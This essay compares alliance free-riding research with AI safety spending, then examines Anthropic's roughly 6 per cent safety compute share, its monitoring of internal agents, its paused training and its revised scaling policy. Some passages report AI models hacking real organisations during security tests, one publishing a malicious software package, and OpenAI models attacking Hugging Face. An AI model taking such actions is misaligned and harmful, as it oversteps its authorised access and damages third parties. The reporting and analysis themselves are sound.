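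The test has little power, because with fifteen countries a correlation must reach about 0.45 to pass the one-tailed threshold that Olson and Zeckhauser used. The 0.31 for 1990 is thus compatible with a moderate tendency for larger allies to pay more. The values near zero later in the decade are harder to reconcile with a strong tendency. They mean that size by then predicted little about which allies would pay more, and they are not evidence that small allies regularly paid the larger shares.

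Sandler and Murdoch attribute the change to a shift in NATO's strategy. The alliance at first relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which could protect an extra ally at almost no extra cost. In 1967 it adopted the doctrine of flexible response, under which it would first meet a conventional attack with conventional forces. Troops guarding one stretch of border cannot guard another, so a country that neglected its own army became an inviting target. Each country now received more of the benefit of its own defence spending, which gave small members a reason to spend regardless of what the United States did.

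Earlier studies that Sandler and Murdoch review mostly fit this account. These studies found that larger allies spent significantly higher shares up to about 1966, and rarely afterwards. But one of them, Bruce Russett's from 1970, found that the correlation between size and share had begun to fall markedly in 1961, six years before the new doctrine. The change in strategy may have reinforced a decline that had other causes.

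In a further test, Sandler and Murdoch compared each ally's share of NATO's total military spending with its share of the benefits. They estimated the benefits by averaging a country's share of the alliance's GDP, population and exposed borders, since these are what armies protect. In 1990 the Netherlands paid 1.47 per cent of the total and received an estimated 1.54 per cent of the benefits, while France paid 8.45 per cent and received an estimated 6.39 per cent. They did not detect a systematic gap between the two shares across the 1990s. With so few countries, this is only mild evidence that no gap exists, and they acknowledged that giving the three measures equal weight was a guess.

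### Separating free-riding from wider ambitions

Plümper and Neumayer (2014), in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, argue that all comparisons of this kind are flawed. The United States had troops in about 150 countries and most of the world's aircraft carriers. It would spend a larger share of GDP on defence than Denmark even if NATO did not exist, because it has interests all over the world and Denmark does not. The gap between their shares therefore does not show that Denmark is free-riding.

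Plümper and Neumayer looked at changes in military spending instead of levels, because global interests help explain why a country has a large military budget but explain much less about why that budget grows by 5 per cent one year and 1 per cent the next. They studied twelve of the smaller NATO members from 1956 to 1988 and estimated two numbers for each. The first was how strongly its military spending grew when American spending grew. The second was how strongly it grew when Soviet spending was growing faster than American spending, which meant the alliance was losing ground. A value of 1 means an ally fully matched the growth. They called a country a free-rider if its two numbers added up to less than 1.

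All twelve except Portugal, which scored about 1.1, fell below the line. Portugal was a dictatorship for most of the period, and when Plümper and Neumayer looked only at its democratic years, they found that it free-rode too. The other results held up in several alternative versions of the analysis, but in one of them West Germany, which had scored about 0.6, could no longer be classed as a free-rider.

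The degree of free-riding was almost unrelated to the size of an ally's economy. Its correlation with GDP was 0.10, which was not close to significant. Norway scored about 0.5 and Denmark about 0.4, while Britain and France, with much larger economies, had negative scores. Location was a better predictor. With Portugal left out, allies that bordered a member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, or were within 150 miles of one by sea, free-rode less (a correlation of −0.72), and free-riding tended to increase with the distance between an ally's capital and Moscow. These correlations rest on eleven countries, so one or two unusual cases could change them considerably. But they match the pattern of 2026, when the threat came from Russia rather than the Soviet Union.

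The method can also misjudge how much an ally contributes. An ally that started with low spending and then matched American growth every year would pass the test while leaving most of the cost to others, and one that started with a heavy burden could fail because its budget grew slowly. Plümper and Neumayer controlled for the initial level of spending, but they accept that their ranking of countries could mislead. Britain's low score is better evidence of how it reacted to events than of how much it contributed.

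### Beyond NATO

NATO may be a poor sample because it is a single alliance with one dominant member. *Alliances and Collective Goods* (1987) examined seven alliances from before 1945 and found that the public-goods theory could not adequately explain how their members shared the burden. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, covered 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. He measured each state's economic weight by its share of the alliance's combined GDP and compared changes in military spending. He found little evidence that states with a small share free-ride.

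Elias (2017), in *The likelihood of local allies free-riding*, found more support for the theory in 144 requests that the United States made to its local allies during the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. Even when the United States explicitly asked for a contribution to a shared security good, the local ally had a 45 per cent chance of free-riding. That chance depended on whether the United States could shut the ally out of the benefit, as the theory predicts. All the allies in the study were small, however, so it cannot show whether larger ones would have free-ridden less.

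| Study | Cases | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and Zeckhauser | 14 NATO members, 1964 | Defence as a share of output | Larger members gave larger shares |
| Sandler and Murdoch | 15 to 18 NATO members, 1990–99 | Defence as a share of output | No significant link with size |
| Plümper and Neumayer | 12 NATO members, 1956–88 | Response to American and Soviet spending growth | Most free-rode, whatever their size |
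| Alley | 204 alliances formed 1919–2007 | Changes in military spending by economic weight | Little free-riding by small members |
| Elias | 144 American requests in three wars | Whether the local ally contributed | Free-riding in almost half |

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating the claim that allies leave costs to a dominant partner with the claim that the smallest allies do so most. Plümper and Neumayer support the first claim but reject the second, and Sandler and Murdoch's results also count against it. In addition, 1964 fell near the end of the period when a shared nuclear deterrent dominated NATO's defence, so a finding from that year may not hold for alliances in which each member gets more of its protection from its own army.

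Another explanation is that allies negotiate, threaten and trade favours, which the basic theory leaves out. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* argues that a protector can raise an ally's spending if the ally faces a serious threat and fears abandonment. In the 1970s the United States pressed both South Korea and Japan to build up their own defences. It had far more success with South Korea, which shared a land border with its enemy, than with Japan, which was protected by the sea, although Japan's economy was twenty-five times larger.

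A less flattering explanation for the Baltic states' high defence spending is that a small state on a dangerous border may spend heavily partly to keep a large protector interested. A protector may also tolerate low spending by an ally that offers military bases or a favourable trade agreement. In either case, the share of GDP spent on defence reflects a bargain, so it is hard to tell from it how much a country cares about the common good.

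### What carries over to AI safety

If size only weakly predicts how much allies contribute, even with decades of records, a small organisation that spends heavily on AI safety is less surprising than the simple theory suggests. To explain its spending, it helps to look for some gain or fear that its larger peers do not share, comparable to a small state's border with Russia.

An invasion threatens Estonia more than Portugal, which gives Estonia more reason to spend on defence. The gravest risks from AI may not give any country a similar reason to do more than others, because an AI system that escaped human control would not obviously stop at any border. A government can buy some protection for itself alone, for example by securing its own networks, but most of the private returns, such as reputation and influence, resemble those that Denmark might have gained from peacekeeping. Greater exposure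 to a threat is therefore the best-documented reason for overcontribution in defence but the least applicable to AI safety. Moral commitment and standing among peers apply better, but less evidence supports them.

The bargaining that allies use over defence spending applies only partly to AI safety. The United States could threaten to withdraw its troops from an ally that spent too little, but nobody can withdraw a published safety method from a company that did not help pay for it. Access to unreleased models and computing power is easier to withhold. A large developer may therefore have leverage over a small research group, but a small contributor has little over a large free-rider.

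AI safety differs most from aid and defence in how contributions are counted. Aid donors have the 0.7 per cent target and report their spending under common rules to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. NATO (2026) has published comparable defence spending figures since 1963, using a single definition that includes military pensions and failed research projects but excludes civil defence. AI safety has no agreed target, common definition or audited total, so each company decides for itself whether research that makes a model both safer and more useful counts as safety.

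Even good accounts of spending can be disputed. Estonia's prime minister said in July 2026 that his country was investing almost 7 per cent of GDP in defence, ICDS reported. That included 5.4 per cent for core defence, which NATO estimated at 5.1 per cent, and 1.5 per cent for related projects, which NATO's official figures do not cover. Estimates also change over time. In June Euronews (2026) gave Estonia's share for 2025 as 3.38 per cent, below the new 3.5 per cent guideline, but revised figures a month later put it at or above the guideline. If figures for a small, closely watched state differ this much under a shared definition, figures for AI companies that each use their own definition are likely to differ much more.

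When one NATO ally gives another military aid, the donor counts it and the recipient does not. This rule would be worth copying, because it would prevent double counting between a foundation and the research group it funds. It would not show what the money achieved. NATO's figures have the same limit, since a country that spends a high share of GDP on defence may be paying for pensions as well as air defences. But Olson and Zeckhauser could rank fourteen governments by what they spent. Nobody can yet do that for the companies that build advanced AI, so the evidence on them has to come from individual cases, using whatever each company discloses.

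## How much Anthropic puts into safety for its size

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus gives detailed figures for revenue, computing costs and staff, but none for safety. The only direct measure of its safety effort is the company's own estimate of how it used its computing power during one week in July 2026. Combining that estimate with the prospectus figures gives a rough idea of what the effort costs, but comparing it with rivals' efforts is much harder.

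### From small company to OpenAI's equal

Anthropic was clearly a smaller actor at the start of 2026. Its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, about 1 per cent of the roughly $400 billion that Alphabet, which owns Google, took in that year. Meta took in about $200 billion. OpenAI is a closer match because it also earns its money from AI alone. Its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Anthropic's was less than half that, having passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

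Within nine months Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) recalled that in December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought this was perhaps the most likely outcome for the year ahead. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and made slightly more in the first three months than in all of 2025. Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that the company amended its prospectus on 2 November to add the third quarter, when revenue reached $17.0 billion.

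| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, around the end of 2025 | over $9 billion | over $20 billion |
| Valuation, spring 2026 | $965 billion (May) | $852 billion (March) |
| Annual rate of revenue, September 2026 | about $68 billion | near $70 billion |

OpenAI's last figure is uncertain because it comes from unnamed sources in a September Axios report. Anthropic's is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Anthropic was still growing quickly, so its annualized revenue at the end of September was probably higher.

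Other measures show the same rapid growth. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170 per cent in a year to about 5,300 at the end of September, which implies just under 2,000 employees a year earlier. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

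So Anthropic stopped being clearly smaller than OpenAI between May and September 2026. It is still much smaller than Alphabet and Meta, since even its third-quarter revenue rate is only about a sixth of Alphabet's 2025 revenue and a third of Meta's. But those two companies earn most of their money from advertising, and neither reports the cost of its most advanced AI work separately. Their AI laboratories may be much closer to Anthropic in size than the companies as a whole are.

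The July estimate is limited evidence because it describes Anthropic when the company was already about as large as OpenAI. There is no comparable public figure for the years when Anthropic was clearly smaller.

### Six per cent of research computing

Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026. The measurements cover how much of Anthropic's research AI now does, how the company oversees its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic chose to measure computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

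About 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work, Mint reports. Anthropic calls this estimate conservative. Soni explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Some interpretability research might fall into this category.

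Someone still has to decide whether a project serves safety and capabilities equally or mostly serves safety, and a stricter rule would produce a lower figure. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies count research as capability work if it improves capabilities more than minimally, even if it also improves safety. They also want an outside auditor to check the result and companies to describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from those not counted as capability work. Anthropic's figure is its own estimate for a single week. A large training run that week would have lowered the safety share, and a burst of safety testing before a release would have raised it.

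Compute also leaves out much of what goes into safety. Some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this limitation. The 6 per cent is also a share of research compute, so it excludes safeguards that run while customers use Claude. Dean and Larsen list these safeguards separately in their proposal. In their example, which uses invented numbers, the programs that check for misuse take 4 per cent of a company's total compute, as much as all the research that does not improve capabilities. The example illustrates how a share of research compute could miss a large part of a company's safety work.

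Press accounts also give a second figure, 12 per cent, but disagree about what it measures. Soni reports that safety received 12 per cent of the compute used in research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven research used 12 per cent of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that between 6 and 12 per cent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

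The EconoTimes reading makes some sense because, according to the same article, Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and anyone setting such a limit would need to know the agents' current share. But Soni's reading is also arithmetically possible if human-led research devoted less than 6 per cent to safety. The accounts agree much more closely on the 6 per cent, so it is the safer basis for a dollar estimate.

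### What 6 per cent might cost

The research group Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 spending to research compute. Six per cent of that is about $246 million. This figure applies a share from one week in 2026 to spending from 2025, when the share may have been different. Epoch AI took the spending figure from press reports and calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

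The $246 million would be about 5.4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or 2.5 per cent of Anthropic's total expenses, which Epoch AI estimates at $9.7 billion. The $246 million excludes salaries. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, which together came to about $2.9 billion. If a tenth of that sum had paid for safety work, including it would add $290 million and more than double the estimate.

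Growth changes the result even if the company's priorities stay the same. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). If research accounted for about 60 per cent of this, as in Epoch AI's figures for 2025, it came to about $11.3 billion.

| Assumptions | Safety compute | Share of revenue |
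|---|---|---|
| 2025, using Epoch AI's estimate | $246 million | 5.4% |
| First nine months of 2026, research uses 60% of compute | about $680 million | 2.0% |
| First nine months of 2026, research uses 40% of compute | about $450 million | 1.4% |

Every row assumes that 6 per cent of research compute goes to safety. The 2026 estimates are well above the 2025 estimate in dollars, but less than half as large as a share of revenue, because revenue grew much faster than spending on compute.

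None of these amounts would strain the company today. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic still has most of the money it has raised. At the end of September it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter was not a sacrifice for safety. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts and a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. That charge exceeds every estimate in the table, but only donations that reach AI safety groups could count as safety spending.

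### The missing figures for rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta appear to have published no figure comparable to the 6 per cent. Without their figures, nobody can tell whether 6 per cent is high or low for the industry.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a much larger share. It pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be spent over four years, to a new team working on how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Less than a year later the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and he soon joined Anthropic. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised amount.

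Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, its 20 per cent would not be directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 per cent. OpenAI promised part of the compute it had in 2023, so the share would have shrunk as the company acquired more. If its total compute had tripled each year, in line with its spending, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 7 per cent of the total after one year and about 2 per cent after two. Anthropic's 6 per cent is a share of the compute it actually used, but it covers only research and only one week.

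Headcounts could help account for salaries, which compute leaves out. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough estimate that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She compared the investment in such roles to a rounding error next to the money spent on making AI more powerful. Her estimate is for the whole industry, though, so it cannot be used to rank companies. Job titles are also an unreliable guide to who works on safety, because an engineer who builds the system that monitors Anthropic's agents may not have "safety" in their title.

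An informal tally of research listed on AI companies' websites up to 2025 used an AI model to sort titles into safety and other work. Safety made up a falling share of Anthropic's posts and a rising share of OpenAI's. On that evidence, Anthropic's reputation as the more safety-focused company would be out of date.

But the tally covered only Anthropic's main research page and missed many safety papers that the company posts on a separate alignment site. This omission lowers Anthropic's share and could make it appear to decline if more safety work moved to the second site over time. Google DeepMind's list includes a large amount of scientific research unrelated to language models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work. All three companies also keep secret most of their research on improving their best models, so it is hard to tell from published work how they divide their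 effort. The tally also counted a short post and a year-long project equally.

Anthropic has published a measurement of its own compute that others could copy, though its rivals have not yet matched it. This is a small public good, since Anthropic gives up some secrecy and outsiders can ask every company the same question. The measurement does not show whether Anthropic's share is the largest.

### Pauses and break-ins

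Besides spending money, a company can contribute to safety by giving up revenue or slowing its research. In August 2026 Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. These are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company also stopped testing its models' hacking abilities with outside partners and reassigned about 150 engineers, nearly 3 per cent of the staff it had at the end of September. It has not said how much it lost by pausing, and the loss would be hard to calculate because it would consist mainly of delayed progress.

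The pause followed serious failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that the company had set up wrongly. Some of the break-ins dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software library, and that the package ran on 15 computer systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

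Anthropic paused the dangerous activity after it had caused harm, so it was partly repairing its own mistake. The pause therefore counts for less as a contribution than if Anthropic had acted before anything went wrong. It still helped others if it prevented further break-ins, and a company less concerned about safety might have carried on.

Ghaffary reports that OpenAI similarly paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Like Anthropic's August pause, this was a response to damage the developer itself had caused. The two developers are about the same size and reacted similarly to comparable incidents, so the August pause does little to show that Anthropic bears an unusual share of the burden.

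Amodei has defended the company by pointing to other costly decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange in which Amodei cited the delayed release of the Mythos model, while Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed conduct that counted against the company, including the hacking incidents. The delay is stronger evidence than a pause after an accident, because Anthropic gave up sales before the model had harmed customers. The delay may also have served Anthropic's own interests by protecting it from lawsuits and embarrassment. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic can be the best of the available developers and still fall short of what the situation requires.

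There is also a clear limit to what Anthropic will do alone. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in developing the most capable models. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the others do too. This position is reasonable if safety follows the weakest-link rule.

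### Does a dangerous business owe its safety spending?

A critic could object that Anthropic's safety work is an obligation, not a contribution. A chemical company has to pay for the valves and alarms in its own plant, and its neighbours do not regard them as a gift. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer (one that trains models at or near the most capable level) owes it to the public to pay whatever it costs to keep those models under control.

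Some of Anthropic's safety work protects the public from dangers that Anthropic itself creates. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. A monitoring system checked each action before the agent could carry it out. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. The danger would not exist if Anthropic did not run the agents, so the monitoring can be expensive without making anyone else safer than they were at the start, like the forces that Greece and Turkey built up against each other.

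By contrast, other developers can use a published method for detecting deception on their own models, so it reduces dangers that Anthropic did not create. The 6 per cent figure does not separate this kind of work from monitoring. If most of it went to monitoring, Anthropic's contribution to the public good would be much smaller than the figure suggests.

The objection does not settle how Anthropic compares with its rivals, because they also build dangerous systems and owe the same duty. Suppose each company needed to spend 15 per cent of its research compute to control its models properly. A company that spent 6 per cent while the others spent 2 per cent would be neglecting its duty but still contributing more than its share relative to the others.

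The critic's argument requires a distinction between gross and net contribution. The gross contribution is all the harm that a company's safety work prevents. The net contribution is the difference between the world as it is and a world without the company. The two can be very different, as a hypothetical example shows.

Without any safety work, a hypothetical company's models would cause 100 units of expected harm. Its safety work reduces this to 70, and the methods it publishes prevent another 15 units of harm from other companies' models, so its gross contribution is 45 units. But if nobody would have taken its place, the company leaves the world 55 units worse off, because it adds 70 units of harm and prevents only 15. If less careful rivals would have won the same customers and caused 80 units of additional harm, the company leaves the world 25 units better off with the same safety work.

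Much therefore depends on what other developers would do without Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argues in the prospectus that it will lose to its competitors if it cannot use AI to build better AI. If so, rivals would presumably take over much of its business in its absence, which supports the more favourable calculation. But the same competition gives rivals a reason to speed up whenever Anthropic releases a better model, so the 80 units in the example might be smaller if Anthropic had never competed with them.

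There is better evidence about how quickly Anthropic is advancing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of AI models, studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment found that capabilities were improving at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged in its amended prospectus that it may soon reach the level of "dramatically accelerated progress" defined in its safety policy.

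Faster progress counts against Anthropic's contribution to safety, though it doesn't correspond to a specific amount of danger and some of it may help safety researchers too. During the week in July, Anthropic used nearly sixteen times as much research compute on work it classed as capability as on safety. If all of its research is now moving twice as fast, safety work also has to speed up to keep pace.

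Outsiders cannot yet check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to avoid sharing information that could speed up other developers. That could be a sincere safety measure, since faster rivals might add to the danger, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial position. Without seeing the evidence, readers cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

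OpenAI's deduction for risk would include the attack on Hugging Face. The deduction for a developer that has disclosed no such incidents would be unknown, since it may have had none or may have kept them quiet. A ranking based on known incidents would therefore penalise companies for disclosing them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, and to let them report incidents. If its rivals admit evaluators on the same terms, people will be able to compare the harm each company causes as well as the money it spends on preventing harm.

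## What a safety-focused company gains: mission, reputation, regulation and recruitment

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei said the goal was to make the AI industry better "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic had made a more commercial argument to investors in its draft prospectus, where it called trustworthy AI a collective responsibility and predicted that "the market will reward it" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

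Anthropic may have several sincere reasons to spend on safety: its leaders may want to prevent disasters, customers may trust it more, it may hope for favourable regulation, and researchers may want to work there. These motives lead to much the same behaviour until safety becomes expensive.

### The mission and who controls it

All seven of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021. In Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they said they left to build a company that put safety first. One founder, Jared Kaplan, argued that safety research was held back by a lack of experiments on the most capable models. On this view, a safety-focused company may have to build such models itself, which takes billions of dollars. Vox noted that the argument is convenient for people who want to run a large AI company, though that does not make it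 wrong.

If the mission is the main motive, Anthropic should accept lower profits for the sake of safety even when no customer, regulator or recruit would notice. Its legal form allows this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interest alongside the shareholders'. That gives it some protection if shareholders sue it for failing to maximise profit, but does not commit it to any particular amount of safety work.

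In 2023 Anthropic designed a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would eventually elect three of the company's five directors. The trustees would own no shares, so they would have no financial reason to approve a dangerous but profitable model.

By the time Anthropic went public, its founders had more formal power than this design suggests. The Indian Express reports that they jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on key corporate matters. The trust is still due to elect most of the directors, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The share starts to lose its power only when two or fewer founders, or their successors, remain in the group that controls it.

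Founder control protects the mission from investors who want quick profits. Anthropic warned investors that the founders' decisions could reduce the value of their shares. However, the mission now depends on seven people with a lot of money at stake. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, each founder kept shares worth more than $18 billion. A decision that cut the share price by 10 per cent would cost each founder about $1.8 billion on paper, while the trustees would lose nothing. But a loss of that size wouldn't change how the founders live, so they can still act on their values if they choose to.

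### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had such a framework. The policy described levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model at each level would need. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, a potentially enormous cost that no other company had agreed to bear.

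Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026 and gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026): tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND had said that its highest standard for protecting models from theft was "currently not possible".

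The revised policy also rests on a collective-action argument. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

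This weakest-link reasoning means that even a company that cared only about safety might refuse to pause alone, just as a company that cared only about profit would.

When Anthropic made the change, it kept the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025, including filters that block help with biological weapons, and described their cost as reasonable. It dropped promises that could have been far more expensive. It also acknowledged that no careless rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, so it withdrew its promise to pause before that promise had been tested.

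The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote, which in 2023 applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if any rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic now starts from looser safeguards, rather than strict ones it could relax, and has promised to do more only in certain situations.

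| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

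None of these promises covers the case where a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic added in April that it might consider pausing in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite of Anthropic's policy at first, but came to view it more favorably. They welcomed regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including models used only inside the company. No other frontier developer published such reports in a structured way. Williams and Freund also thought the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

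They also suggested commitments that Anthropic could have made at relatively low cost whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its safety goals. This criticism is stronger than the one about the loss of the pause pledge. The collective action argument may be a good reason for a company not to pause alone, but it does not apply to research that others can use, because each useful result adds to what everyone knows.

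Anthropic's unwillingness to slow down alone is hard to interpret for the same reason. It released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published his September essay calling for a slower pace. Wang and Soni report that the company told investors its revenue depends on new models and that frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends staying at the frontier on safety grounds. He argues that a company can set an example that rivals feel pressure to follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and that the leading company has the most influence.

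If he is right, almost anything that helps Anthropic commercially also helps its mission, and outsiders cannot tell which one it is pursuing. But Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that the strategy still partly works from behind. After several AI companies signed a White House accord in September, Anthropic had said that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei later agreed that this could have been handled better. If a company can promote safety from second place, the mission does not by itself justify every effort to be first.

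### Whether customers pay for safety

Amodei has also argued that safety helps sell models. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his claim that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. As in the joint-product model, the qualities that make the product better for customers also make it safer for everyone else.

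Safety work can help Anthropic's business. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that most of the company's revenue came from other companies that built its models into their own products. A bank that does this has good reason to care whether the model follows instructions. But this explains why Anthropic would contribute more than its share only if it gains more from safety, relative to its size, than its rivals do, which is not obvious. Google may gain less from a reputation for careful AI, but a scandal could damage its much larger search and advertising business.

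If reputation is Anthropic's main motive for safety work, it should spend more on faults that customers notice than on dangers to third parties. Amodei's defence of the company suggests that it spends on both. He lists its very strong safeguards against biological misuse among the decisions that were commercially costly, which implies that customers do not reward every kind of safety.

Sales offer some indirect evidence about what buyers want. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave fairly easily. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 per cent from the second quarter to the third, when it disclosed the break-ins by its models. Growth was slower than before, but Mowshowitz attributes that to other causes: users disliked several of the Opus models, another model had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive. He adds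 that Anthropic struggled during the quarter compared with OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

Buyers who put safety first are unlikely to have turned to OpenAI that summer. The figures suggest that customers cared more about quality than about either company's safety record, but they do not show that customers ignored safety. One quarter is a short period, and a business might distinguish between accidents in a developer's tests and the behaviour of the model it uses every day.

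In its draft prospectus, Anthropic was less confident than Amodei had been in public. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, Wang and Soni report. It also warned that failing to manage the risks could harm its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Safety might therefore pay mainly by preventing losses, even if it wins few new customers.

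An accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Anthropic told investors in a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives Anthropic and each of its rivals the same selfish reason to want the others to be careful, so it does not explain why one of them would contribute more to safety than the rest.

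The prospectus is not neutral evidence either. A company that promised investors a return on safety could be sued if the return never came. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down how much it would sacrifice for safety to look like a normal company. When Anthropic addresses researchers or the public, it has an incentive to play up those sacrifices.

### Rules that might suit Anthropic

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one company in it, bends regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in a post on X in October 2025, claiming that the company was spreading fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. Earlier that year, Big Technology had reported a similar complaint from unnamed critics, who thought Amodei wanted to "shut out the competition".

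Amodei replied to Sacks in a statement the same month, pointing out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The law requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic had published one in 2023, and the company says the principles behind such frameworks helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a European code of practice.

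Anthropic did support a law that required what it was already doing, which is consistent with the regulatory motive. But the law probably gave it little advantage over its main rivals, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that followed Anthropic. Any fixed cost of complying would also have been a heavier burden for Anthropic than for Google, which was much larger in 2025. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger law than California passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous.

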